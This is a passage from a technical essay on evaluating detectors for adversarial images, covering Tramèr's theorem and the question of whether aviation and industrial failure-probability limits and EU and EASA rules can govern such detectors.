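DEM works with an existing network and doesn't change its labels, which matters to an operator who can't retrain the network. A system that uses smoothing also still needs a safe response to doubtful inputs. A quicker version of the smoothing procedure, which returns a label without certifying a radius, abstained on 4% of ordinary ImageNet images when it used 1,000 samples and on 1% when it used 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make it abstain much more often by finding a change, slightly smaller than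 the certified radius, that leaves the vote almost evenly split.

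## Attacks that the detector was not built on

A miss rate measured on one attack predicts how often the detector will miss new inputs from the same attack at the same strength, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the miss rate for other attacks.

Suppose an attacker can change an input by at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the attacker succeeds on every genuine input that has a point within $\varepsilon$ that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. A test attack finds only some of these points. If it succeeds on 3% of images, the worst-case success rate is at least about 3% and could be 100%.

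A real attack can use a different method or strength from the attacks in the test, or it can come from someone who knows about the detector. Detectors often work fairly well against a new method, less reliably against a new strength, and worst against an attacker who knows about the detector.

### New methods and new strengths

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for models such as CLIP, which score how well an image matches a text. The detector compares each image with a fixed set of general text prompts and condenses the scores into 43 numbers. These include how strongly the image matches each of seven groups of prompts, and how much the scores change when the image is slightly blurred or shifted. A small neural network turns the 43 numbers into a detection score.

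This detector was trained on PGD alone and tested on four other attacks, using three datasets and three versions of the model. The AUC ranged from 90.1% to 99.8%, which is good, but the losses are larger than they look. In one CIFAR-10 test against Carlini and Wagner's attack, a detector trained on that attack had an AUC of 99.6%, while the one trained on PGD had 90.4%. The chance that a random adversarial image scores below a random genuine one was therefore 9.6% instead of 0.4%.

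NeuroTrace, the graph-based detector, also detected unfamiliar attacks well, but its miss rates are uncertain because the tests were small. Its worst result was against PGD, after training only on attacks that don't use gradients. It caught 93.3% of the adversarial images, probably 28 out of 30, so the true miss rate could be from about 1% to 22%. Ben Hmida and Khan also trained one detector on a mixture of all six attacks. Its accuracy on each was at least 99.75%, compared with 96.75% to 99% for detectors trained on a single attack. As they point out, the mixed detector had been trained on every attack in the test, so these results don't show how well it would detect unfamiliar ones.

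Attacks with different names can be nearly the same. The multiLID detector, for example, transferred well from PGD to the closely related BIM but failed on less similar attacks.

A detector can do as badly against a new attack strength as against a new attack method. The LID detector missed most CIFAR-10 attacks once Lu and colleagues raised the attacks' confidence, and in the independent retest it did worst against the smallest changes to the inputs. Testing at a single strength can therefore miss the strengths at which a detector fails.

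### Detector-aware attackers

Many early detectors failed once attackers took them into account. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (*Learning to Verify*, 2026) designed a detector with such attackers in mind. They leave the classifier unchanged and add a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. They train the verifier to label adversarial images correctly, using images aimed at both networks. In use, the classifier chooses a label, and the detector flags the image if the verifier has too little confidence in that label. They set the confidence thresholds to flag about 5% of genuine images.

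The table shows the adversarial recall of this detector and four simpler ones at a false alarm rate of 5%. Each was tested against an attacker who knew that detector and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. STL-10 is a collection of photographs with ten labels.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Classifier's highest confidence score | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
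| Energy, a score based on all the logits | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.07% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The verifier is far better than the others, but it still misses more than half of attacks. Almost all of its advantage comes from training on detector-aware attacks. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, leaving out that training cut the AUC from 81.7% to 1.0%, so the detector scored nearly every adversarial image as more normal than a typical genuine one.

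Vashagh and Razavi-Far also made the training images imitate "activation signatures", patterns of activity typical of genuine images with the target label. This improved the verifier's accuracy on genuine CIFAR-10 images but lowered the detection AUC from 83.2% to 79.1%.

Two attack methods absent from the verifier's training gave almost the same recall as PGD, but both are similar to PGD and had the same limit of 8/255. When an attack was instead limited to a Euclidean distance of 3.0, the verifier caught only 2.7% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN, about half the rate at which it flagged genuine images. The AUCs were still better than guessing, at 64.5% and 71.5%, so AUC alone would have hidden this failure.

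On STL-10, the verifier caught 62% of the images from the Euclidean attack. Image size may explain the difference from CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so the attack's limit of 3.0 allows much larger changes than any in the verifier's training. The same change to all 27,648 numbers of a full-size STL-10 image moves it by 5.2. If the experiment used full-size images, a distance of 3.0 was well within the range the verifier had trained on.

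*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that is meant to stay partly secret. It rounds each pixel value up or down to a nearby prime number, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. For example, 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. The detector compares the image's neighbours after this rounding with its neighbours in the network's activations. An attack is expected to move the image towards a wrong label in the activations while changing the rounded version much less, and the detector checks for this mismatch.

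On CIFAR-10, the detector was wrong less than 5% of the time for 12 of 13 attacks, and 14.3% of the time for the other, which blurs the image. When the attacker knew the design but not the secret bits, the detector's error rate on three datasets rose from typically 2–5% to 10–16%.

The word "provable" in the title applies only under certain conditions. Kaul and colleagues prove a lower limit on the difference between the mismatch for adversarial images and the mismatch for genuine ones. The limit is a term that grows with the square of the size of the change, minus a term for the ordinary spread of genuine images, or zero if the result is negative. Their guarantee about errors applies only when the limit is above zero, so it may not cover small changes. It also depends on assumptions about how the network responds to changes.

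Tests against detector-aware attackers can overstate a detector's performance if the attack is weak. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran such tests in their work on text prompts. The average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 79.3% for their own detector and 65.6% for LID, the lowest of the five they compared. A Mahalanobis detector reached 74.1% against PGD. In *Learning to Verify*, the same researchers reduced a simplified Mahalanobis detector to 0.6%. The networks were different, but the gap is so large that the first attack was probably far from the worst case. If so, LID's 65.6% also overstates its robustness.

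### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector that withstands all attacks up to a certain size can use it to build a classifier that withstands all attacks up to half that size.

The original classifier and its detector together form one system $D$, which either returns a label or rejects the input. $D$ is robust at a genuine input $x$ with correct label $y$, up to distance $\varepsilon$, if it returns $y$ for $x$ itself and either returns $y$ or rejects for every other input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

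The new classifier never rejects. Given an input $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

1. Run $D$ on $\hat{x}$. If $D$ returns a label, output that label.
2. If $D$ rejects $\hat{x}$, search for any point $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that $D$ accepts, and output $D$'s label for $x'$.
3. If there is no such point, output a random label.

Now suppose that $D$ is robust at $x$ up to $\varepsilon$, and that an attacker has changed $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to produce $\hat{x}$. If $D$ accepts $\hat{x}$, it must return $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $D$ rejects $\hat{x}$, there is always something for the search to find: $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and $D$ accepts it. The search may find a different point $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

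$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

Since $D$ accepts $x'$ and is robust at $x$, its label for $x'$ must also be $y$. The new classifier is therefore right in every case.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

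Tramèr also proved the converse, that one can turn a classifier robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector robust up to $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/2$. If it accepted an adversarial input with a wrong label, the classifier would have to give some point halfway between that input and the original both the wrong label and the correct one, which is impossible.

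The search in the second step may be impossible to carry out. With $\varepsilon$ at 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take nine values within $\varepsilon/2$, in steps of 1/255, which makes about $10^{2931}$ images. Faster searches exist, but for a neural network none is guaranteed to find an accepted point.

The theorem does not rule out robust detection. A detector could be as robust to changes of up to 8/255 as the best classifier is to changes of up to 4/255. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern. Tramèr cites a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255, and a detector with 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

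One could object that an impractically slow classifier may be easier to build than a fast one, so a strong detector need not imply any breakthrough. Tramèr replies that the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Results on CIFAR-10 support this but don't prove it: networks trained on attacks can withstand attacks on all their training images, but not on new ones. The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches, such as stickers, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality.

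### Checking published claims against the theorem

To compare a detector with known classifiers, Tramèr starts from 100% and subtracts the classifier's ordinary error rate, the false alarm rate and the miss rate. He applies this to a CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 and tested against detector-aware attacks with a Euclidean distance of up to 4. The three rates were 5%, 20% and 19%, which leaves 56%. If those rates held for every possible attack, the theorem would give a classifier that is right on at least 56% of images under any attack up to distance 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was right on 10%. He thinks it much more likely that the test attack was too weak than that the detector was a huge breakthrough.

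On MNIST, the same detector's test allowed changes of up to 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. So an attacker could often replace one genuine digit with another, and no detector could flag the result without also flagging genuine images.

Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 had results that implied the existence of a classifier better than any known at the time. For one of them, LID, the MNIST results implied 99% accuracy under attacks up to distance 2.1, where the best known classifier reached 72%. Most of these detectors had been tested only on fixed attacks. Their published error rates may be correct for those attacks, but they are not believable as worst-case rates.

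The same calculation works for newer detectors. For NeuroTrace against PGD, the three rates were about 5%, 1% and 9.5%, which leaves 84.5% for changes of up to 0.3 per value. If this held in the worst case, it would imply a classifier with 84.5% accuracy at 0.15, but the best one in Tramèr's comparison reached only 44% at about 0.05. Ben Hmida and Khan do not claim that it holds in the worst case, and say that they have not tested attackers who know about the detector. For the verifier on CIFAR-10, the rates were about 7%, 5% and 61%, which leaves 27% at 8/255. This would imply a classifier with 27% accuracy at 4/255, and Tramèr lists one with 79%, so the verifier's result is easy to believe.

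### What a convincing evaluation must include

An evaluation can support a claim about unseen attacks only if it meets several conditions:

- It states the distance measure, the largest allowed change, what the attacker knows and what stays secret. It also checks that every adversarial input respects the limit.
- It includes methods, strengths and distance measures that were absent from training, and gives the worst result as well as the average.
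- It includes attacks aimed at this particular detector and shows that they fool the classifier. In the GraphRectify tests, for example, Vashagh and Razavi-Far showed that the attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 85% to 9%.
- It gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate at a threshold chosen in advance, with enough inputs to make both reliable.
- It compares the result with the best robust classifiers at half the distance.

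An evaluation also has to show that its attacks are strong. A longer attack should evade the detector at least as well as a short one, but GraphRectify's AUC was higher against an attack with 100 steps (91.2%) than against a one-step attack (83.6%). Part of the difference may come from one-step images that failed to fool the classifier, but it still suggests that the longer attack was not finding the worst case. Another check is to run the same attack on a detector already known to be weak. If the attack fails to evade that detector, the attack is probably at fault.

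Even an evaluation that passes all these checks gives only a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate. An upper bound requires a proof, such as the one for randomised smoothing.

### Raising the attacker's costs

A detector that doesn't stop every attack may still be useful if it makes attacks harder. How much harder depends on what the attacker can do. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on images of digits, evading a detector required only slightly larger changes to the image. Against the verifier on CIFAR-10, about 61% of attacks get through, so an attacker who can retry freely needs fewer than two attempts on average.

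The verifier is more useful if the operator can block an attacker after the first flag. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have less than a 1% chance of getting ten adversarial images in a row past it. But an attacker with a copy of the detector can test images privately and submit only those that pass, so they may never trigger a flag. A secret component, such as the one in Kaul and colleagues' detector, makes private testing less reliable as long as it stays secret.

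Detectors also add to the defender's computation. The verifier runs a second network on every image. The full version of the detector based on text prompts took about 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on a data-centre processor, compared with 6 milliseconds for a simple check of the model's confidence.

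## The failure probabilities that regulators set

A detector's error rate is a share of inputs, such as 3% of adversarial images missed. Aviation regulators instead limit how often a harmful effect on an aircraft may occur per hour of flight, and the strictest limit is one in a billion. Engineers calculate such probabilities for parts that wear out or break, but not for software errors. It is unclear whether a deliberate attack has a probability that anyone could compare with the limit.

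### Severity classes and their limits

The manufacturer of a large aeroplane has to list the aeroplane's failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. Losing every cockpit display during a landing is an example. The more severe the effect, the less probable it has to be. The current US limits are in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular that replaced a 1988 version.

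The table gives the limit for each class. The last column shows how often a condition exactly at its limit would occur in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 90,000 hours.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Expected occurrences in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | $10^{-3}$ | 90,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | $10^{-5}$ | 900 |
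| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | $10^{-7}$ | 9 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | 0.09 |

European limits are the same. According to Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, guidance AMC 25.1309 from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits catastrophic conditions to $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. Small aircraft can have looser limits. For the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, the FAA has accepted $10^{-6}$ for catastrophic conditions.

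These probabilities are averages per flight hour. The FAA divides the number of times a condition is expected to occur in the life of all aircraft of one type by their total flying hours. In practice, an engineer calculates the probability for a typical flight and divides it by the flight's length in hours. If an aircraft uses a camera only for landing and its flights last five hours, a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour allows a failure probability of $5 \times 10^{-9}$ per landing.

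The figure of one in a billion comes from accident statistics and a guess at how many kinds of failure could be catastrophic. According to the Joint Aviation Authorities' *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, large aircraft historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing $10^{-7}$ among 100 conditions gives $10^{-9}$ for each, a calculation the International Federation of Airworthiness repeats. If all 100 conditions occurred at exactly that rate, the fleet in the table would have nine catastrophic accidents.

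A manufacturer can't satisfy the FAA just by calculating a probability below the limit. The agency treats the limit as a guideline that supplements engineering judgment, and accepts a calculated probability up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. It generally doesn't accept a calculation as the only evidence that a condition is extremely improbable. It also doesn't allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophe, so the designer has to assume that any one component will fail on any flight, however reliable it is.

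### From the aircraft down to its software

Engineers derive limits for an aircraft's parts from the limit for the whole aircraft, using a process described in ARP4754, a recommended practice from the standards body SAE International. For each function of the aircraft, such as steering during a landing, they identify what could happen if it failed or worked incorrectly, and how severe that would be. For each severe failure condition, they draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, and work backwards from the limit to a maximum failure probability for each component.

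Suppose a catastrophe follows if a landing system gives wrong guidance and the monitor that should notice has already failed. The monitor fails silently once per 100,000 hours, and mechanics test it every 100 hours. The chance that it is out of order is then at most about one in 1,000, which is the most the FAA's guidance allows for a hidden failure of this kind. To stay within the limit, the landing system may give wrong guidance at most once per million hours:

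$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9}$$

If other combinations can cause the same catastrophe, their probabilities add up, and each gets only part of the budget.

Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if the failures are independent. The FAA counts failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. Failures in two copies of the same neural network that use the same camera would probably count as one, because an image that fools one copy fools the other. Two different networks would be better, but the transfer attacks described earlier show that one image can often fool both.

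Software gets no failure rate in this process. It gets a level from A to E, according to the severity of what it could cause, and the level determines how much work the developers have to do. The requirements are in DO-178C, published by the US standards body RTCA:

| Level | Worst effect | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in a decision, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
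| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No required coverage of the code |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

The objectives in DO-178C include tracing each line of code to a requirement and having someone other than its author check it. DO-178C states that meeting a software level does not imply any failure rate, so safety engineers may not enter a failure rate for the software in a fault tree as they would for a circuit board.

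This is because software doesn't wear out. A fixed program gives the same output for the same input and internal state, so if it goes wrong, the mistake was there from the start. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended, and an error as a mistake by crew or mechanics, or in the requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures, but the agency does not count them as failures. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts a disciplined development process as the way to limit errors.

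ARP4754 also gives some credit for independence. If a catastrophe would require two independent functions to both go wrong, developers may build one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B.

Neural networks fit badly into this scheme. A network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, and processing a single test image runs nearly all of it. Full statement coverage is therefore easy to reach but provides almost no evidence about whether the network labels images correctly.

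### Industrial machinery and cars

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets a target for each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for functions needed at most once a year and another for functions needed more often or all the time.

| Level | Dangerous failures per occasion when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
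|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

A dangerous failure stops the function from acting when it should. If the valve closes for no reason and halts the plant, that is a safe failure and does not count toward the target. In principle, the target covers dangerous failures from every cause, but the calculation covers only random hardware failures, including those where one cause disables several parts. For design and software errors, the standard prescribes development techniques instead, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict how often such errors will cause failures.

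ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, is narrower because its numerical targets cover only random hardware failures that violate a safety goal. It grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The target failure rate is below $10^{-8}$ per hour for ASIL D and below $10^{-7}$ for ASIL C. For ASIL B, $10^{-7}$ is only a recommendation, and ASIL A has no target. Software errors don't count towards these rates, so a car's vision computer could meet the ASIL D target even if its network mislabelled one road sign in ten.

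A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers harm caused by systems in which nothing is broken, such as a network that misreads a sign. Developers choose and justify their own acceptance criteria, and the standard does not cover cyberattacks.

The limits of $10^{-8}$ for a car and $10^{-9}$ for an aircraft are therefore on different scales, and neither limits how often a neural network may give a wrong label.

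### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Developers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make the model make mistakes ("adversarial examples or model evasion"). The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists safety components in transport among the high-risk uses.

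Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on the share of attacks a detector may miss. The article clearly covers detectors, but the developer and, eventually, whoever checks compliance must decide whether one that misses a tenth of attacks is "appropriate".

European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details, and they have drafted a cybersecurity standard for the Act. According to iTeh's *prEN 18282*, a standards distributor's summary, the draft offers objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given goal. Those criteria could make compliance easier to judge, but someone still has to set the goal.

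An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 15 applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA is responsible for writing those rules.

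### EASA's proposals

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules set out general specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, the requirements increase with the AI's authority and its effect on safety.

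The proposal is not yet law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA also publishes a concept paper that tells applicants what it is likely to require of them. In June 2026, it released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August, and EASA still lists the paper as a proposed issue.

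According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, the concept paper requires numerical generalisation bounds and evidence that the network is stable and robust under all the conditions it is meant for, including rare ones. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on the ones its developers used. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet these requirements, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input.

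Even a valid generalisation bound would be of limited use against an attacker. The usual bounds assume that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, but an attacker picks inputs because the network gets them wrong.

In September, EASA (2026) presented its approach to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. It wants robustness tests before approval and monitoring afterwards, and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage "performance degradation, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour". A detector for adversarial inputs could be part of an applicant's answer, but the account gives no figure for how many attacks the detector would have to catch. EASA cautions that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and this applies to any detector that hands doubtful inputs to a person.

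The FAA's existing circular is stricter on that last point. A manufacturer that relies on the crew to respond to a warning must verify that the sensors and logic can always detect the situation, that the crew will recognise the warning, and that they can act in time.

### Technical standards in preparation

Aviation has no finished standard for developing machine-learning systems. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working on one since 2019, to be published as ARP6983 and ED-324. The draft described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than level C, so a manufacturer can't use it for a network whose errors alone could cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition, which would need level A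 or B.

The draft does not cover information security, for which the committee approved a separate group in July 2025. The draft, which is meant to govern how developers build a network, therefore largely excludes attacks that make the network mislabel an input.

The first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. The committee's EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on information security for aviation AI has the same status and target date.

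ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission are preparing a more general standard on measuring robustness with statistics, ISO/IEC 24029-3. The draft that ISO (2025) circulated in December 2025 includes the label-flip methods of Webb and colleagues and of Tit and colleagues. A network passes if its estimated probability of violating a robustness property is below a "critical probability". The user chooses this number in advance, based on the task and good practice, and must justify it. A user could follow the standard with a critical probability of either $10^{-2}$ or $10^{-9}$.

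The draft devotes only a few lines to adversarial robustness. It suggests measuring how often a network mislabels inputs under attacks such as the fast gradient method and projected gradient descent (PGD), with a fixed limit on how much an attack can change each input. It does not require tests against attackers who know about a detector.

ISO lists ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 as under development, with voting on the draft closed. It reached that stage on 28 April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's catalogue entry for the standard.

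### Whether an attack is a failure

If someone paints a pattern beside a runway and the network in a landing system mislabels the scene, the system has failed in the ordinary sense, because it no longer does what its designers intended. It is much less clear that this failure has a probability per flight hour.

The FAA's guidance suggests treating attacks separately. Engineers assessing a failure condition take account of external events such as lightning, icing and bird strikes, but the agency's definition of an external event excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". So the one-in-a-billion limit was never meant to include the chance of an attack on the aircraft.

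There are good reasons for this. An engineer can estimate from past data roughly how often birds hit aircraft, but attackers might change their behaviour after reading the safety assessment. How often they attack depends on their motives and on how likely they think they are to succeed, so the defence itself changes the rate. Attacks also may not be independent. Worn parts fail on different aircraft at different times, but an image that fools one aircraft's network should fool every aircraft with the same software, and an attacker could use it on all of them in one day. A fault tree that multiplies probabilities as if the failures were independent would give a badly misleading answer.

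One can also object that the network has not failed, because it has computed exactly the function that its weights define and would give the same wrong label every time it received that input. On this view, the vulnerability is a development error, like a bug. A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE similarly describes a deployed machine-learning model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Read strictly, this would rule out every large network known today, because they all mislabel some inputs. But the presentation also calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which permits some errors and makes numerical limits relevant again.

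The case for a numerical limit on the risk from attacks is also reasonable. A crash harms passengers just as much when someone causes it deliberately. Without an acceptable level of risk, nobody can decide whether a defence is good enough, and security specialists do rank attacks by likelihood. Regulators could express uncertainty about attackers as a subjective probability, as insurers do for terrorism. Katz and colleagues move in this direction when they judge the results of DEM, their detector for deliberate attacks, by what aerospace needs.

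I think the stronger case is against the number, at least as a direct extension of the limit of $10^{-9}$.

 The limit rests on accident statistics and independent failures, and a subjective attack rate offers neither.

Under FAA practice, aircraft designers have to assume that any single component will fail, whatever the probability, and make sure that the result is not catastrophic. They could instead treat adversarial inputs in this way, by assuming that one will succeed and designing the rest of the aircraft to survive it. The FAA already does without a failure probability for some evacuation equipment, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine one. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

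### Aviation's security rules

Aviation already handles attacks under separate rules. The main document is RTCA's DO-326A, which EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-202A. A companion document, DO-356A (ED-203A in Europe), describes the methods. EASA added a security requirement to its rules for large aeroplanes in 2020 and accepts these documents as a way to meet it.

The process resembles a safety assessment. Engineers list what an attacker could reach, work out what harm an attack could do, and grade it on the same scale from minor to catastrophic. They then describe how an attack might unfold and estimate how feasible it is from factors such as the skill, equipment and access it requires. If an attacker could cause a severe effect too easily, they add protection. Testers also try to defeat the protection, which is similar to testing a detector against an attacker who knows about it. The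 result is a judgment that the risk is acceptable, and no step requires a measured probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour.

These rules cover "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction" with aircraft systems. That includes forged data, so they cover an attacker who feeds altered images into a camera's data link. But the definition excludes physical attacks. A pattern painted beside a runway reaches the network as ordinary light through a working camera, without anyone gaining access to the electronics. It may therefore fall outside both sets of rules, since the safety rules exclude sabotage.

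EASA also separates safety assessment from information security in its work on AI. The 2024 issue of its concept paper covers them in separate sections, and EASA lists the EU's information security regulation for aviation organisations among the rules related to its AI rulemaking.

### Adversarial inputs without an attacker

Leaving attackers out is one way to keep the numerical limits. Levy and Katz did this with RoMA, which covers only random noise. The rate at which this noise flips the network's label can go into a safety calculation if the noise resembles what the sensor will encounter.

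But adversarial inputs rarely arise without an attacker, as the linear classifier used earlier shows. The worst-case change moves its weighted sum 96 times as far as one standard deviation of random noise. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, each with fresh noise. To keep the expected number of flipped labels below $10^{-9}$ per hour, the strictest limit in aviation, each image must lie about 7.5 standard deviations from the boundary between labels. An attacker could still flip the label of such an image with 7.5/96, or about 8%, of the allowed change, so meeting the limit for noise would give the classifier almost no protection against an attack.

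The result is very sensitive to the distance from the boundary. At five standard deviations, noise would flip a label about once every 100 hours. Real disturbances such as glare or dirt on a lens also change many neighbouring pixels together, and may flip labels much more often than noise that is independent in each pixel.

But most of a network's mistakes in ordinary use occur on undisturbed inputs. The ResNet that Katz and colleagues used mislabelled about 12% of its unaltered test images. Without an attacker, such mistakes dominate the failure rate, and a detector built for adversarial inputs addresses a tiny part of it. The detector has a purpose when there is an attacker, but the limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour comes from rules that exclude deliberate attacks.

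## Whether a detector's error rates can meet the limits

The argument for using a neural network with a detector in an aircraft is that, although the network alone is too easy to fool, the detector catches nearly every adversarial input, and a person or a backup system deals with whatever it flags. If the detector misses few enough, the combination stays within the regulator's limit. Katz and colleagues argue that DEM, their detector for aviation, can meet the failure probability that safety engineers set for the component if its automatic check is accurate enough. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, also treats detecting errors at run time as one of two routes to certification, the other being to design a network that makes fewer errors.

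The argument needs four premises:

- The regulator's limit applies to wrong labels that an attacker causes.
- The detector's miss rate, converted to failures per hour, is below the limit.
- Tests have shown that the miss rate is that low, and it stays that low in use.
- Whoever receives the flagged inputs handles them safely.

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours was not written for deliberate attacks. Even if it applied to them, detectors' published error rates would be too high by many orders of magnitude, and no feasible amount of testing could show that a much better detector met the limit.

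### From a miss rate to failures per hour

A miss rate is a share of adversarial inputs, so it has to be converted before anyone can compare it with a limit per hour:

$$\text{failures per hour} = N \times a \times m \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions per hour, $a$ the share of inputs that are adversarial, $m$ the miss rate, and $h$ the chance that a wrong label accepted by the detector leads to the failure condition.

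A network that makes one decision a second makes 3,600 an hour. If its detector misses 1% of adversarial inputs, the expected number of catastrophic failures per hour is $36ah$, where $a$ is the fraction of inputs that are adversarial and $h$ is the probability that a missed attack causes a catastrophe. To keep this number below $10^{-9}$, $ah$ must be below $2.8 \times 10^{-11}$. If one missed attack in 1,000 caused a catastrophe, the limit would allow at most one adversarial input every 10,000 hours.

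The table gives the highest miss rate that meets the limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour.

| Adversarial inputs | If every miss is catastrophic | If one miss in 1,000 is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Every input, at one per second | $2.8 \times 10^{-13}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| One per hour | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| One per 1,000 hours | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1% |
| One per 10 million hours | 1% | No detector needed |

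A detector with a 1% miss rate cuts the number of successful attacks by a factor of 100. Any further reduction needed to meet the limit has to come from attacks being rare or mistakes being harmless. In the bottom row of the table, a 1% miss rate is good enough, but only under an assumed attack rate that no operator can demonstrate. A determined attacker can raise the attack rate to the one in the top row.

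Regulators average over all the flying hours of an aircraft type, but even very rare attacks can push that average over the limit, because attacks are likely to come in bursts. Suppose attackers target one flight hour in ten million and alter every image during that hour. At a 1% miss rate, the detector misses about 36 of the 3,600 images. If a single miss is enough to cause a crash, and misses are independent, the attack is practically certain to succeed. The average is then one catastrophe per ten million hours, which is a hundred times the limit and almost the same rate as without the detector.

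### Errors that persist from frame to frame

Misses in a video are correlated, because frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. Whether this helps the operator depends on what it takes to cause harm.

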